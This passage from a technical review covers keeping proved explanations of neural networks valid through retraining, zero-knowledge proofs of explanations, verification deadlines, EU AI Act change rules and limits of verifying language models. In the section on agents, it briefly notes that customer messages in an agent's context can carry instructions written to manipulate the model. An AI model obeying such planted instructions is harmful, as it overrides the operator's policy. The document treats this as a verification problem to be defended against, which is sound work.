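Kern and Teuber also ask whether a certificate could guide retraining so that the certificate stays valid. Pham and Sun (2024) describe one way to do this in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*. Their certificates record an interval for each neuron, much like the layer sets of Cheng and Yan. During retraining, they add a few synthetic inputs from each proved region, labelled by the old network, and penalise neurons that leave their intervals. Afterwards they check the intervals and, if the check fails, try to verify the property again.

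If that fails too, the program adjusts the network. If a neuron's interval is [p, q] and its weighted inputs add up to between m and M, any bias between p − m and q − M keeps the neuron within its interval. If no such bias exists, the program widens the interval step by step, within what the rest of the proof allows. It stops as soon as it can restore the property, because wider intervals can reduce the network's accuracy.

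In the running example, such an adjustment also changes who is accepted. After the weight of a falls to 2.8, the operator makes {a} sufficient again by raising the model's constant from −3 to −2.7, which gives a lowest score of 0.1. But an applicant at (0.9, 0.1, 0), whom the retrained model would have rejected with a score of −0.28, now scores 0.02 and is accepted.

In Pham and Sun's tests, ordinary retraining kept 37 of 42 proved properties of aircraft networks and none of the 50 robustness properties of digit and object classifiers. Their method kept all 92. Its synthetic inputs alone were enough to keep 41 of the 42 aircraft properties and all 50 robustness properties. Only one network needed the repair step, which adjusted its biases and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, so the tests provide little evidence about that step.

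They also retrained a digit network four times, adding two new digits each time. All 25 robustness certificates, which concerned images of 0 and 1, remained valid, but the final network recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7. Keeping a fifth of the old training data raised overall accuracy from 34 to 90 percent. With the same share of old data, the object classifier reached 34 percent accuracy with the certificate method and 46 percent without it, but only 8 of the 25 properties still held without the method.

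A stricter approach is to confine every update to a proved region. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute as large a region of parameter settings as they can in which every model meets a given requirement. When training produces a model outside the region, they replace it with a nearby one inside. Unlike in the delta-robust approach, the operator adapts the update to fit the proof instead of hoping that the update stays within range.

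For {a}, one such region contains every model with nonnegative weights for b and c in which the weight of a and the constant add up to at least 0.1. Updating the weight of a to 2.8 makes this sum −0.2, so the updated model is outside the region. The nearest model in the region has a weight of 2.95 for a and a constant of −2.85.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the method to preserve accuracy on earlier tasks. They estimated that accuracy from a sample, so their guarantees for new data are probabilistic. They didn't test sufficiency claims, which cover a region of inputs and need no such sample. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to systems that learn by trial and error and are required to take only safe actions.

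### Proving the computation for a hidden model

Anyone who checks a certificate needs the model's weights, which a bank will usually keep secret. This secrecy makes it easy for the bank to use one model for decisions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short published value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the bank can't later claim to have committed to different ones. A zero-knowledge proof shows the customer that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

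The protocol works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public.
2. The customer submits an application and a second random number.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both correctly with the committed weights.
4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitments.

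The explanations come from LIME, which samples points around the input, runs the model on them, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports the features with the largest weights. A dishonest bank could choose sample points that make a discriminatory decision look harmless. ExpProof prevents this by generating the points from both random numbers, so neither side controls them.

The proof covers the model's output at every sampled point. Proving each step of the linear fit would take a lot of computation, so the bank proves that the result is close to the best possible. It supplies a second set of numbers from which anyone could calculate a limit that no fit can beat, and the proof shows that the bank's fit comes close to that limit. As with Farkas multipliers, the answer is much easier to check than to find.

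ExpProof covers four variants of LIME, which use one of two sampling methods, with or without extra weight for nearby points. It also covers BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby point with a different class, then explains the model's behaviour there. Yadav and colleagues tested it on credit and income data with 14 to 23 features. The table shows results for 300 sampled points, with Gaussian sampling and equal weights.

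| Model and method | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

The customer's share of the work is negligible, but the models were very small. The neural networks had 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and the forests had five or six trees. The networks' weights also had to be rounded to four decimal places, which reduced test accuracy by about 1 percent.

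An explanation can be misleading even when its ExpProof proof is valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model whose LIME explanations look unbiased, and that preventing this would require a proof about the training as well.

The bank can also prove that an explanation is true while keeping its model hidden. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a program that produces zero-knowledge proofs of robustness by showing that the bank calculated CROWN's linear bounds correctly. The same approach should work for sufficient explanations if the explained features are held fixed. Because PANDA uses bounds without case splits, it would probably need larger explanations than an exact verifier. The bank could prove minimality separately with a zero-knowledge proof that the model gives each witness a different class from the original input.

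### New versions, new commitments

For a public model, version control is simple. The operator stores a fingerprint of the weights with each certificate, compares it with the running model's fingerprint, and rechecks the certificate if the two fingerprints differ.

When the model is hidden, any change to its weights requires a new commitment, and a new architecture also changes the statement that the bank has to prove. Old proofs remain valid for the old commitment, so a customer refused in March can still check the March proof in June, even if the bank has since deleted the March weights. To offer 10,000 customers proved explanations under the June model, the bank needs 10,000 new proofs. Producing them one after another, at 1.17 minutes each, would take about eight days on the server that Yadav and colleagues used.

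Customers also need to know which version decided their case. ExpProof ties each proof to one commitment, but it doesn't stop a bank from holding two valid commitments and choosing between them for each applicant. To avoid suspicion, the bank could publish a dated list of commitments that it can't edit later, keep only one in force at a time, and include the relevant commitment in every decision letter. If it phases in a new model, it would have to publish in advance how it assigns applicants to versions.

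Delta-robust explanations could greatly reduce the computation needed after an update. The explanation {a} in the running example holds for every model whose parameters have moved by less than 0.5. After an update, the bank could prove in zero knowledge that the new committed weights are within that distance of the old ones. This single proof would show that every explanation already proved for that range also holds for the new model, and the computation it takes would depend on the size of the model instead of the number of customers. Yadav and colleagues didn't build this. The bank would also first need a zero-knowledge proof that each explanation holds throughout the range, which is harder than proving it for one model.

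## Continuous verification under a deadline

An operator that wants proved explanations of its running model has to finish each proof before the model changes again. A bank that needs eight days to prove 10,000 explanations of a model can't keep up if it retrains every week, because it will replace the model before the last proofs are ready.

### How much of the time a proof covers

Suppose an operator updates the model every U minutes and starts one proof of length T right after each update. The operator has no proof for the first T minutes and a valid one for the rest of the interval. The covered share of the time is

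1 − T/U, or zero if T is at least U.

If a proof takes 4 minutes to run and must be rerun after every update, the model has a current proof 93 percent of the time when updates come hourly, but only 20 percent of the time when they come every 5 minutes. In systems that act step by step, the input changes too. A controller that chooses an action ten times a second makes 200 decisions during a 20-second proof, so a proof about a single input is out of date long before it finishes.

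Faster proofs help most when updates are frequent. Halving the 4-minute proof time raises coverage from 93 to 97 percent when updates come hourly, but from 20 to 60 percent when they come every 5 minutes. A speedup of 2.4, IVAN's average on image classifiers, would raise coverage in the 5-minute case to 67 percent. Frequent updates also tend to be small, and reusing an old proof works best for small changes. When Wei and Liu made the inputs or weights change up to five times as fast, their methods saved less time.

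One machine quickly falls behind when it has many explanations to prove. With 15 explanations, 4 minutes per proof and hourly updates, the last proof finishes just as the next update arrives, and each explanation has a current proof for an average of 47 percent of the time. Fifteen machines, one per explanation, would bring every explanation back to 93 percent.

The formula only matters for claims about the model in use. A proof about why the bank refused a loan in March is just as good if it finishes after the next update. The only deadline is how long the applicant is willing to wait for a letter, and four minutes is well within that.

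### Starting the next proof early

An operator can avoid the gap by proving an explanation for a range of models instead of one. A delta-robust explanation remains valid while the parameters stay in the range, which gives the operator time to complete the proof for the next range. Wei and Liu prepare each new interval network in the background and make its intervals wide enough to cover five times the largest weight change seen in a single step.

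Suppose each proof takes time T and covers a range of parameters centred on the model in use when the proof starts. Let R be the time the parameters take to leave that range, counted from the start of the proof. If the operator starts a second proof when the first finishes at time T, the second finishes at 2T. There is no gap in coverage between the two proofs as long as R is at least 2T.

In the running example, the proved range for {a} lasts for at least 24 updates of up to 0.02 each. With an update every 5 minutes, the 25th arrives after 125 minutes, so each range proof can take up to an hour without leaving a gap. A proof for a single model that took more than 5 minutes would be out of date before it finished.

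This works only while the explanation is still true. Suppose every update lowers both the weight of a and the constant by 0.02. The lowest score with a fixed then falls by 0.04 each time and reaches 0 at the 25th update. After 12 updates it is 0.52, so a new range around the current model allows changes below 0.26, which is enough for 12 more updates. The new proof doesn't delay when {a} stops being valid, so the operator has to have the larger explanation {a, b} ready by the 25th update.

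The operator can also keep the parameters within the range. *SafeAdapt* takes the update from any gradient-based training method and clips each parameter back into its certified interval. This takes one comparison per parameter, so it adds hardly any delay after an update. It is harder to choose the region before the new data arrive. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the largest region may be large only in directions that don't help with the next task, and suggest using a sample of the expected data to choose a better one. If several requirements apply, the parameters must stay where all the certified regions overlap. With thousands of proved explanations, each with its own region, the overlap might leave the model very little room to learn.

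### Checks in order of cost

If a new model arrives without such a guarantee, the operator can start with checks that take a fraction of a second and run the slower ones only if necessary.

| Step | What success proves | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare version identifiers | The model is the same, so the old proof applies | Whether the change affects the explanation |
| 2. Compare the parameters with a proved range | The explanation is sufficient | Whether it is also sufficient outside the range |
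| 3. Run the model on the original input and the stored witnesses | The class is the same and every feature is still needed | Whether other witnesses exist |
| 4. Check the certificate and repair it if necessary | The explanation is sufficient | Whether it is false or needs a different proof |
| 5. Verify incrementally | The explanation is sufficient | Nothing after a counterexample, everything after a timeout |
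| 6. Search for a new explanation | The new set is sufficient, and minimal if the search finishes with no timeouts | Whether a smaller set would do |
| 7. Label the explanation unproved | Nothing | Whether it is true |

The operator doesn't always need to run every step. If the model now assigns the original input to a different class, the old explanation is for a prediction the model no longer makes, and the operator can go straight to step 6. If step 2 succeeds, the operator still needs step 3 to confirm that the explanation is minimal, unless the range proof covered the witnesses too.

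Different updates to the running example need different steps. Lowering the weight of a from 4 to 3.9 keeps the model inside the proved range, so step 2 settles sufficiency. Lowering it to 3.5 takes the model just outside that range, but the stored multipliers (1, 2, 1) still produce a contradiction, 0.5 ≤ 0, at step 4. If the constant rises to +0.5, the witness fails at step 3 but the certificate passes at step 4. The operator can then issue {a} as a sufficient explanation while step 6 searches for a smaller one and finds the empty set. If the weight of a falls to 2.8, trying to repair the certificate at step 4 produces the counterexample (1, 0, 0), so the operator can skip step 5 and find {a, b} at step 6.

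A version identifier is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a system that keeps hashes for separate components of a model and reuses earlier results for those that haven't changed. These results show which layers an update changed, and so which stored bounds are still valid, but they only verify the integrity of the files, not how the model behaves.

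A model's identifier should cover its weights, its allowed input range, its decision threshold and the versions of any systems that supply its inputs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hospital where one system rates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses the rating to set its alarm threshold. An update to the first can push the second outside the range of inputs on which its provider validated it, even if the second system hasn't changed. An identifier based only on the second system's weights would still match, but a proof about that system might no longer cover the inputs it receives.

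Running a check that takes time C before a proof that takes time T saves time on average only if the check succeeds in more than C/T of cases. On the aircraft networks that Isac and colleagues tested, checking a minimized certificate took about 3 percent as long as ordinary verification, so running the check first would save time if it succeeded in more than about 3 percent of cases. On their digit network, it would have to succeed in more than 29 percent.

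The sequence as a whole is a proposal, and no published system appears to run it. The parts are at different stages:

- Hash comparison and running a model on stored inputs are routine.
- Researchers have built tests for proved ranges, but tried them on counterfactuals and other properties, not on sufficient explanations.
- Certificate checkers exist, while certificate repair is still a research question.
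- IVAN and Olive verify updated networks incrementally, but their tests concerned robustness and limits on outputs.
- Several programs search for new explanations, each on an unchanged network.

### From changing code to changing networks

The idea of a standing process comes from software. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) described formal reasoning that follows a codebase as it changes, which fits how companies now develop software. He argued that this would bring formal methods to more programs and programmers, and outlined successful cases from industry.

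One such process protects Amazon's cloud services. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the company Galois proved the correctness of cryptographic algorithms in s2n, a library that secures internet connections for hundreds of millions of users. Amazon's development system reruns the proofs after every code change and keeps code that fails out of production. The proofs needed careful design at the start, but the system can often rerun them automatically after a change. Dodds and colleagues consider this automation necessary for use in production.

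Cheng and Yan studied the problem for neural networks under the name "continuous safety verification", looking for ways to carry safety results over to a fine-tuned driving network. A later workshop paper, *Toward Continuous Verification of DNNs* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), summarises two earlier methods, apparently FANC and IVAN, and explores how incremental verification could support real-world systems.

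Later work has produced better components. *MUC-G4* (2025) verifies compressed networks incrementally, using a technique that logic solvers use to learn from dead ends. According to the paper, earlier methods apply the old search order to the compressed network without adapting it, but that criticism fits plain reuse better than IVAN's full method. The program by De Palma and colleagues and the 2026 experiment with conflict clauses do compute explanations, but both reuse results only while the network stays the same. Das and colleagues automated deciding when to use templates, also for one network at a time.

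None of these is a process that watches for updates, rechecks stored explanations and withdraws those that fail. The s2n process also benefits from program edits usually being more local than network updates, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce.

### What to do before the proof is ready

Amazon's policy is to hold back the change until its proofs succeed. An operator who does the same with a model never has to issue an unproved explanation, but needs some way to make decisions in the meantime. For systems that adapt as they run, Wei and Liu require a proof before every use of the network's output. If the network fails, the operator has to stop the process and repair the network, which Wei and Liu leave to future work. A bank could let applications wait, but a moving robot can't always pause.

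Usually the old model can keep running while the new one is being proved. Suppose a proof takes 20 minutes and training produces a new model every 5 minutes. If the operator releases each model immediately, it is replaced before its proof is finished, so coverage is zero. If the operator instead proves the newest model available, releases it after 20 minutes and then starts on the next, every model in use has a proof. However, the operator then releases only every fourth model, and the model in use is always between 20 and 40 minutes old. This delay hardly matters for a credit model, but if an update fixes a dangerous fault, the operator should release it without waiting for its proof.

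An operator might also run both models, using the new one wherever its explanation already has a proof. This is risky for decisions about people, because explanations tend to be hardest to prove for cases with small margins. In lending, applicants close to the threshold would stay with the old model longest, so the time a proof takes would affect who gets a loan.

The third policy is to release the new model immediately and mark its explanations as pending. The old explanation is a reasonable one to give if it has passed step 3. The operator later sends a confirmation or a correction. This policy suits decisions that people can review afterwards, but not advice that someone may act on straight away, such as an income to aim for. For a controller that makes 200 decisions during a proof, pending explanations are useful only in the log, where an investigator can read them later. If the operator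 published the share of pending explanations that turned out to be false, readers would know how far to trust new ones.

### Stopping the search at the deadline

The standard search for a minimal explanation has a sufficient set at every moment, so if it can't finish by the deadline, the operator can stop it and use the current set. Computer scientists call this an anytime method. The explanation from a stopped search is true but may be larger than necessary, so it needs a label saying it hasn't been shown to be minimal.

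Bassan and colleagues found that, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, explanations of CIFAR-10 objects averaged 308 of the 1,024 features with their merged networks and 449 with the direct search. For road signs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, the averages were 231 and 502, respectively.

On digits, with a limit of 100 seconds, merged networks of a fixed size did worse than the full method, whose explanations averaged 204 pixels. Their explanations averaged 507 pixels with 10 percent of the neurons kept, 286 with 50 percent and 373 with 90 percent. The smallest networks have bounds too loose to free many pixels, while the largest take so long that the search runs out of time.

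Some searches can leave the operator with nothing proved if they stop early. One is the search for the smallest explanation through contrastive examples, which builds up a set of features until it includes at least one from every example. The set may not be sufficient until the list of examples is complete.

After an update, an anytime search would normally start again with every feature fixed. An operator could save much of this work by storing the sequence of sets from the previous search, each with one feature fewer than the last, although nobody appears to have tested this. If one of these sets is sufficient for the new model, so are all the larger ones before it. A binary search can therefore find the smallest stored set that is still sufficient. For a digit with 784 pixels, this takes about ten queries instead of 784. In the running example, the stored sequence is {a, b, c}, {a, b},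 {a}. After the update to 2.8, {a} fails and {a, b} passes. The result may not be minimal for the new model, but an ordinary search can start from it in the time that remains.

Anytime methods are far too slow for decisions made every tenth of a second. After that little time, the explanation would still contain nearly every feature, so the operator needs proofs prepared in advance for whole regions of states.

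### Fallback controllers

In a safety-critical system, missing a deadline can mean acting without a valid guarantee. Engineers often add a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify fully in advance and takes over when the main controller loses its guarantee. At Rinast's crossroads, the fallback is to turn both lights red, which the controller must do within 100 time units of a failed check.

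The system has to switch to the fallback before the old guarantee expires. In the running example with a falling battery charge, {a} is sufficient while a is above 0.75. If a falls by up to 0.1 per step and the fallback needs two steps to take over, the system has to start switching as soon as a reaches 0.95 or less.

When the proof of an explanation lapses, the robot shouldn't normally switch to the fallback, because an unproved explanation doesn't make its action unsafe. If proofs cover 20 percent of the time, a robot that switched whenever its explanation lacked a proof would spend 80 percent of its time on the fallback. It makes more sense to switch when the safety guarantee lapses and only label the explanation as unproved. Where every action must come with a proved explanation, a linear fallback rule helps because its worst case can be calculated directly from its weights.

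### Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

European law lets providers of some AI systems settle the status of an update before they make it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the AI Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as one if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change. This resembles proving an explanation for a range of models, since in both cases someone defines the permitted changes first and later checks only whether the update is among them. CERRE, whose paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft,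 notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. Operators face the same choice with δ, because a wider range takes more work at the start and less later. But the legal limits concern the system's performance and compliance, and the provisions don't mention formal proofs. A retrained model could stay within its documented accuracy while many of its old explanations became false, and it could leave a proved parameter range while still meeting the legal limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has amended the Act, including Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

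## Large models and explanations of their internal workings

None of the proved explanations so far concerns a language model. The best guide to what verifiers can handle is an annual competition in which programs answer the same verification queries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The table shows how many queries it settled by proof or counterexample.

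| Network | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a query is. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries change only one pixel. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 harder queries about image classifiers trained for provable robustness. It had earlier timed out on about 5 percent of 60,000 queries about the same classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. At that rate, a search that tests each of an image's 1,024 pixels would time out about 51 times, and those timeouts alone would take 14 hours.

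Explanations are limited to smaller networks than single queries are, because each explanation requires many queries. The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues explained with FAME had seven layers, and the largest De Palma and colleagues explained was a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. When pixels could change by up to 0.25, the ordinary explanation for one digit still covered a large part of the image. The pixels for which the verifier had found a counterfactual covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

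Language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, in two or three layers. Some of its image generators also contain transformer layers, but they have only five inputs. Developers of the leading commercial language models don't publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

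Verification programs may improve quickly. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came a close second in the competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. But the main obstacles to verifying language models are inherent in the problem, so better programming won't remove them.

### Cases, attention and open-ended text

Each ReLU neuron has two phases, active and inactive, so a network with 230,000 of them has 2²³⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of phases, a number with about 69,000 digits. Verifiers can handle such networks only because most neurons keep the same phase throughout a small region of inputs. But an explanation of a text lets whole tokens (words or pieces of words) vary, and replacing a word changes the input a lot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten varying tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ different texts.

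Attention layers also loosen the bounds. At each position in the text, the layer computes a weighted average of values from other positions. It computes the weights from the text too, by multiplying pairs of uncertain quantities and applying the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose two positions both hold the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The average is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it allows both to be 0.4 or both to be 0.6 and gives bounds of 8 and 12. After ten such layers, the bounds are about 1 and 62.

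Linear bounds keep some of these links, but splitting into cases helps less with products and softmax than with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear once its phase is known, while products and softmax stay curved however finely the verifier splits their ranges, so each split only improves an approximation. The competition's vision transformers replace layer normalisation, a common step that divides by a quantity computed from the input, with a version whose constants are fixed after training.

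It is also hard to define what a proof about text should prove. A loan model's unwanted outputs are those of the other class, but for a written answer, someone has to define which wordings count as the same decision. If a second network judges this, the proof has to cover that network too. The model also generates its answer one token at a time, so a query about a 200-token answer involves 200 linked copies of the network. Operators often have the model sample tokens at random, so f(x) is not a single output, and the claim has to either fix the random choices or be about probabilities.

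The sentence classifiers in the table show one way to avoid the problem. One is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. Each classifier receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers derived from Sentence-BERT, a language model. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and rephrasing, and took the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. α,β-CROWN then checked whether the classifier recognises every point in the box. It proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

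Both results concern points in a box of embeddings, so a counterexample may correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a box that passed. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, so it stays correct if the operator updates Sentence-BERT, but the same sentences may then lie outside their boxes.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for queries, lets one query refer to several networks or to several uses of the same network. An operator could use it to state that an old model and its update agree throughout a region, which the earlier format couldn't express directly. Proving such a claim for a large model is harder than stating it.

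### What changes while an agent runs

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a text and chooses an action, such as looking up an order. A program then carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The agent's state includes its context (the text the model currently reads), any notes it stores for later sessions, and the results its tools return.

Suppose a shop's AI agent grants a refund. Its context contains the policy "refunds within 30 days", a delivery record from five days ago and a long message from the customer. The policy and the delivery record might be a sufficient explanation, meaning they would guarantee the refund whatever the customer wrote. The table shows how different changes affect the claim Suff(f, x, S, D, c).

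| Change | Part of the claim affected |
|---|---|
| New model weights | The model f |
| A new message in the context | The input x, and the features available for S |
| A new stored note | x if the claim fixes the notes, D if it leaves them free |
| Different tool results | x for this decision, D for the results the claim allows |
| A new tool | x, which includes the tool's description, and the possible actions c |

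The context grows at every step, so a proof about one context doesn't automatically cover the same context with another message at the end. The operator can include future messages in D, up to some length, but every added token makes the query harder. A note stored between sessions, such as "this customer abuses refunds", could also change the decision even though the policy, the delivery record and the weights are the same.

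Free text is a particular problem because it can contain instructions. If D allows any customer message, it includes messages written to manipulate the model, and a single one that prevents the refund disproves the explanation. Leaving such messages out of D makes the claim easier to prove, but then something has to keep them out of the running system. An operator could have tools return only numbers and fixed options. For example, a claim about delivery times between 0 and 30 days is much easier to state, and a simple program can check at each step that the tool's result is in that range.

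Developers also tend to replace their leading models within months. A business that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the model's weights, so it can't verify an explanation itself before or after the model is replaced. It would depend on the developer for any proof.

### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

An explanation can also describe what happens inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the algorithm a network's weights implement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such an explanation into a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

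In one experiment, 151 small transformers were trained, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer with one head. The models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs on average. The aim was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy without running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used more of this explanation in some proofs than in others.

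| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 63.3% |

The second proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves about 64³ combinations to check, and the program can compute many intermediate results once and reuse them. The proof needs about 4 million times less computation than running the model on every input. The third proof needs even less because it treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst case within that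 group.

These assumptions loosen the bounds because, as in interval arithmetic, taking the worst case of each part separately ignores effects that cancel. When two parts depend on the same variable, Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the second part over its other variable and adding the result to the first part before taking the worst case. Without this step, the bound in the third proof drops from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

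Errors also build up when a proof uses simplified versions of several matrices that the network multiplies together. Each error may be small, but the proof has to cover the case where the errors combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't combine this badly. If so, the problem is likely to be worse in models with many layers.

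An accuracy bound is also a weaker claim than sufficiency. If the third number is 63, an ideal model outputs 63 whatever the other three numbers are, so the third number is a sufficient explanation. This claim covers 64³, or 262,144, inputs. A proved accuracy of 95.3 percent allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, so the model could be wrong on all of those inputs without contradicting the bound. An operator could test them all in this toy task, but that isn't possible with long texts.

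### Running the same proof on new weights

Each of these proofs has two parts. One is a program that computes a number from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in this architecture, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. After an update, the operator only has to rerun the program, because the argument already covers the new weights.

Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying one model, then ran their proofs on all 151 models. The bound from the second proof varied little between models, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The shared mechanism mattered more here than the distance between the models' parameters, which delta-robust methods depend on. But the task is so simple that all the models learned much the same algorithm, and large models may well learn different ones.

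If an update changes the mechanism, the program still produces a true bound, but probably a low one. Suppose the proved accuracy falls from 95 to 10 percent. The model may have become worse, or it may work differently but just as accurately. The operator can find out which by testing it on random inputs. If its measured accuracy is still 99.9 percent, the old account no longer describes the weights well enough to support a good bound. Gross and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. In proofs that assumed a simplified attention pattern, the bound tended to be higher for models that fitted the pattern better.

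A low bound therefore shows that the explanation needs attention but doesn't provide a new one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes both the weights and an explanation as input. Researchers could try several explanations of an updated model and keep the one that gives the best bound for the least computation, but finding those explanations still takes research.

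### Circuits with proved faithfulness

A more common kind of internal explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour of interest. To test a circuit, researchers replace the values of all other components with constants (called patching) and check whether the output stays about the same. They usually check a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the output stays about the same for whole regions of inputs.

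In their definition, a circuit C is faithful to a network G in a region Z if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_C is the network with everything outside C patched, and δ is the permitted difference in output. To check this with an ordinary verifier, they join the network and a patched copy into one larger network with shared inputs, and ask whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

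The proved circuits were compared with circuits chosen by sampling, on 100 batches of images from each collection. The regions contained small changes to the images in each batch. The table shows average times and sizes, and the share of sampled circuits that were faithful throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled circuit | Proved circuit | Faithful sampled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.23 s, 16.5 parts | 2,971 s, 19.2 parts | 46.5% |
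| MNIST digits | 0.31 s, 12.6 parts | 612 s, 15.8 parts | 19.2% |
| GTSRB road signs | 0.11 s, 28.9 parts | 991 s, 29.6 parts | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet taxiways | 0.01 s, 5.8 parts | 180 s, 6.8 parts | 9.5% |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, which suggests that sampling often misses just a few important parts. These parts are single neurons in the networks for digits and convolutional filters in the networks for other images. All the networks are small vision models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

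A circuit may also depend on the constants used for patching. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second property that allows the patched components to take any values that some input in the region would give them. Of the circuits chosen with the usual constants (zero or an average), 33 to 63 percent had this property. The average time to find a proved circuit ranged from 3 minutes for the taxiway images to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

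Adding a part to a circuit can make it worse, unlike adding a feature to a sufficient set of input features. Suppose a network adds up three parts with the values t, 5 and −5, and patching sets a part to 0. The first part alone gives the right output, t. Adding the second gives t + 5, which is wrong, and adding the third makes it right again. Removing any single part from the full set of three changes the output, but removing the last two together doesn't, so testing single removals isn't enough to show that a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove that testing single removals is enough if the circuit must have both properties, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of patched values from different inputs is also allowed.

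The proofs apply to fixed networks. After fine-tuning, an operator could run the same query with the new weights. A circuit that passes again could still work differently inside, because the proof shows only that the circuit's parts are enough to reproduce the output within δ, not which algorithm they carry out.

### Sampling after each update

For a large language model, the practical alternative is to estimate how often an explanation holds. After each update, the operator draws random inputs, runs the new model on them and counts how often the claim is true. If p is the true share and p̂ the share in a sample of n independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality states that

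P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the number of inputs n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445. This number is the same for a model with a thousand parameters and one with a trillion. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. To have 95 percent confidence that the estimates for 100 successive updates are all within the 0.01 error, an operator needs about 41,500 inputs per update, only a little over twice as many as for a single estimate.

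The estimate applies to the population of inputs the operator samples from. If customers start to ask different questions, or an agent's stored notes change, the old sample may no longer represent how the system is used. The operator also needs fresh inputs after each update, because developers may have used the old ones to choose between versions of the model.

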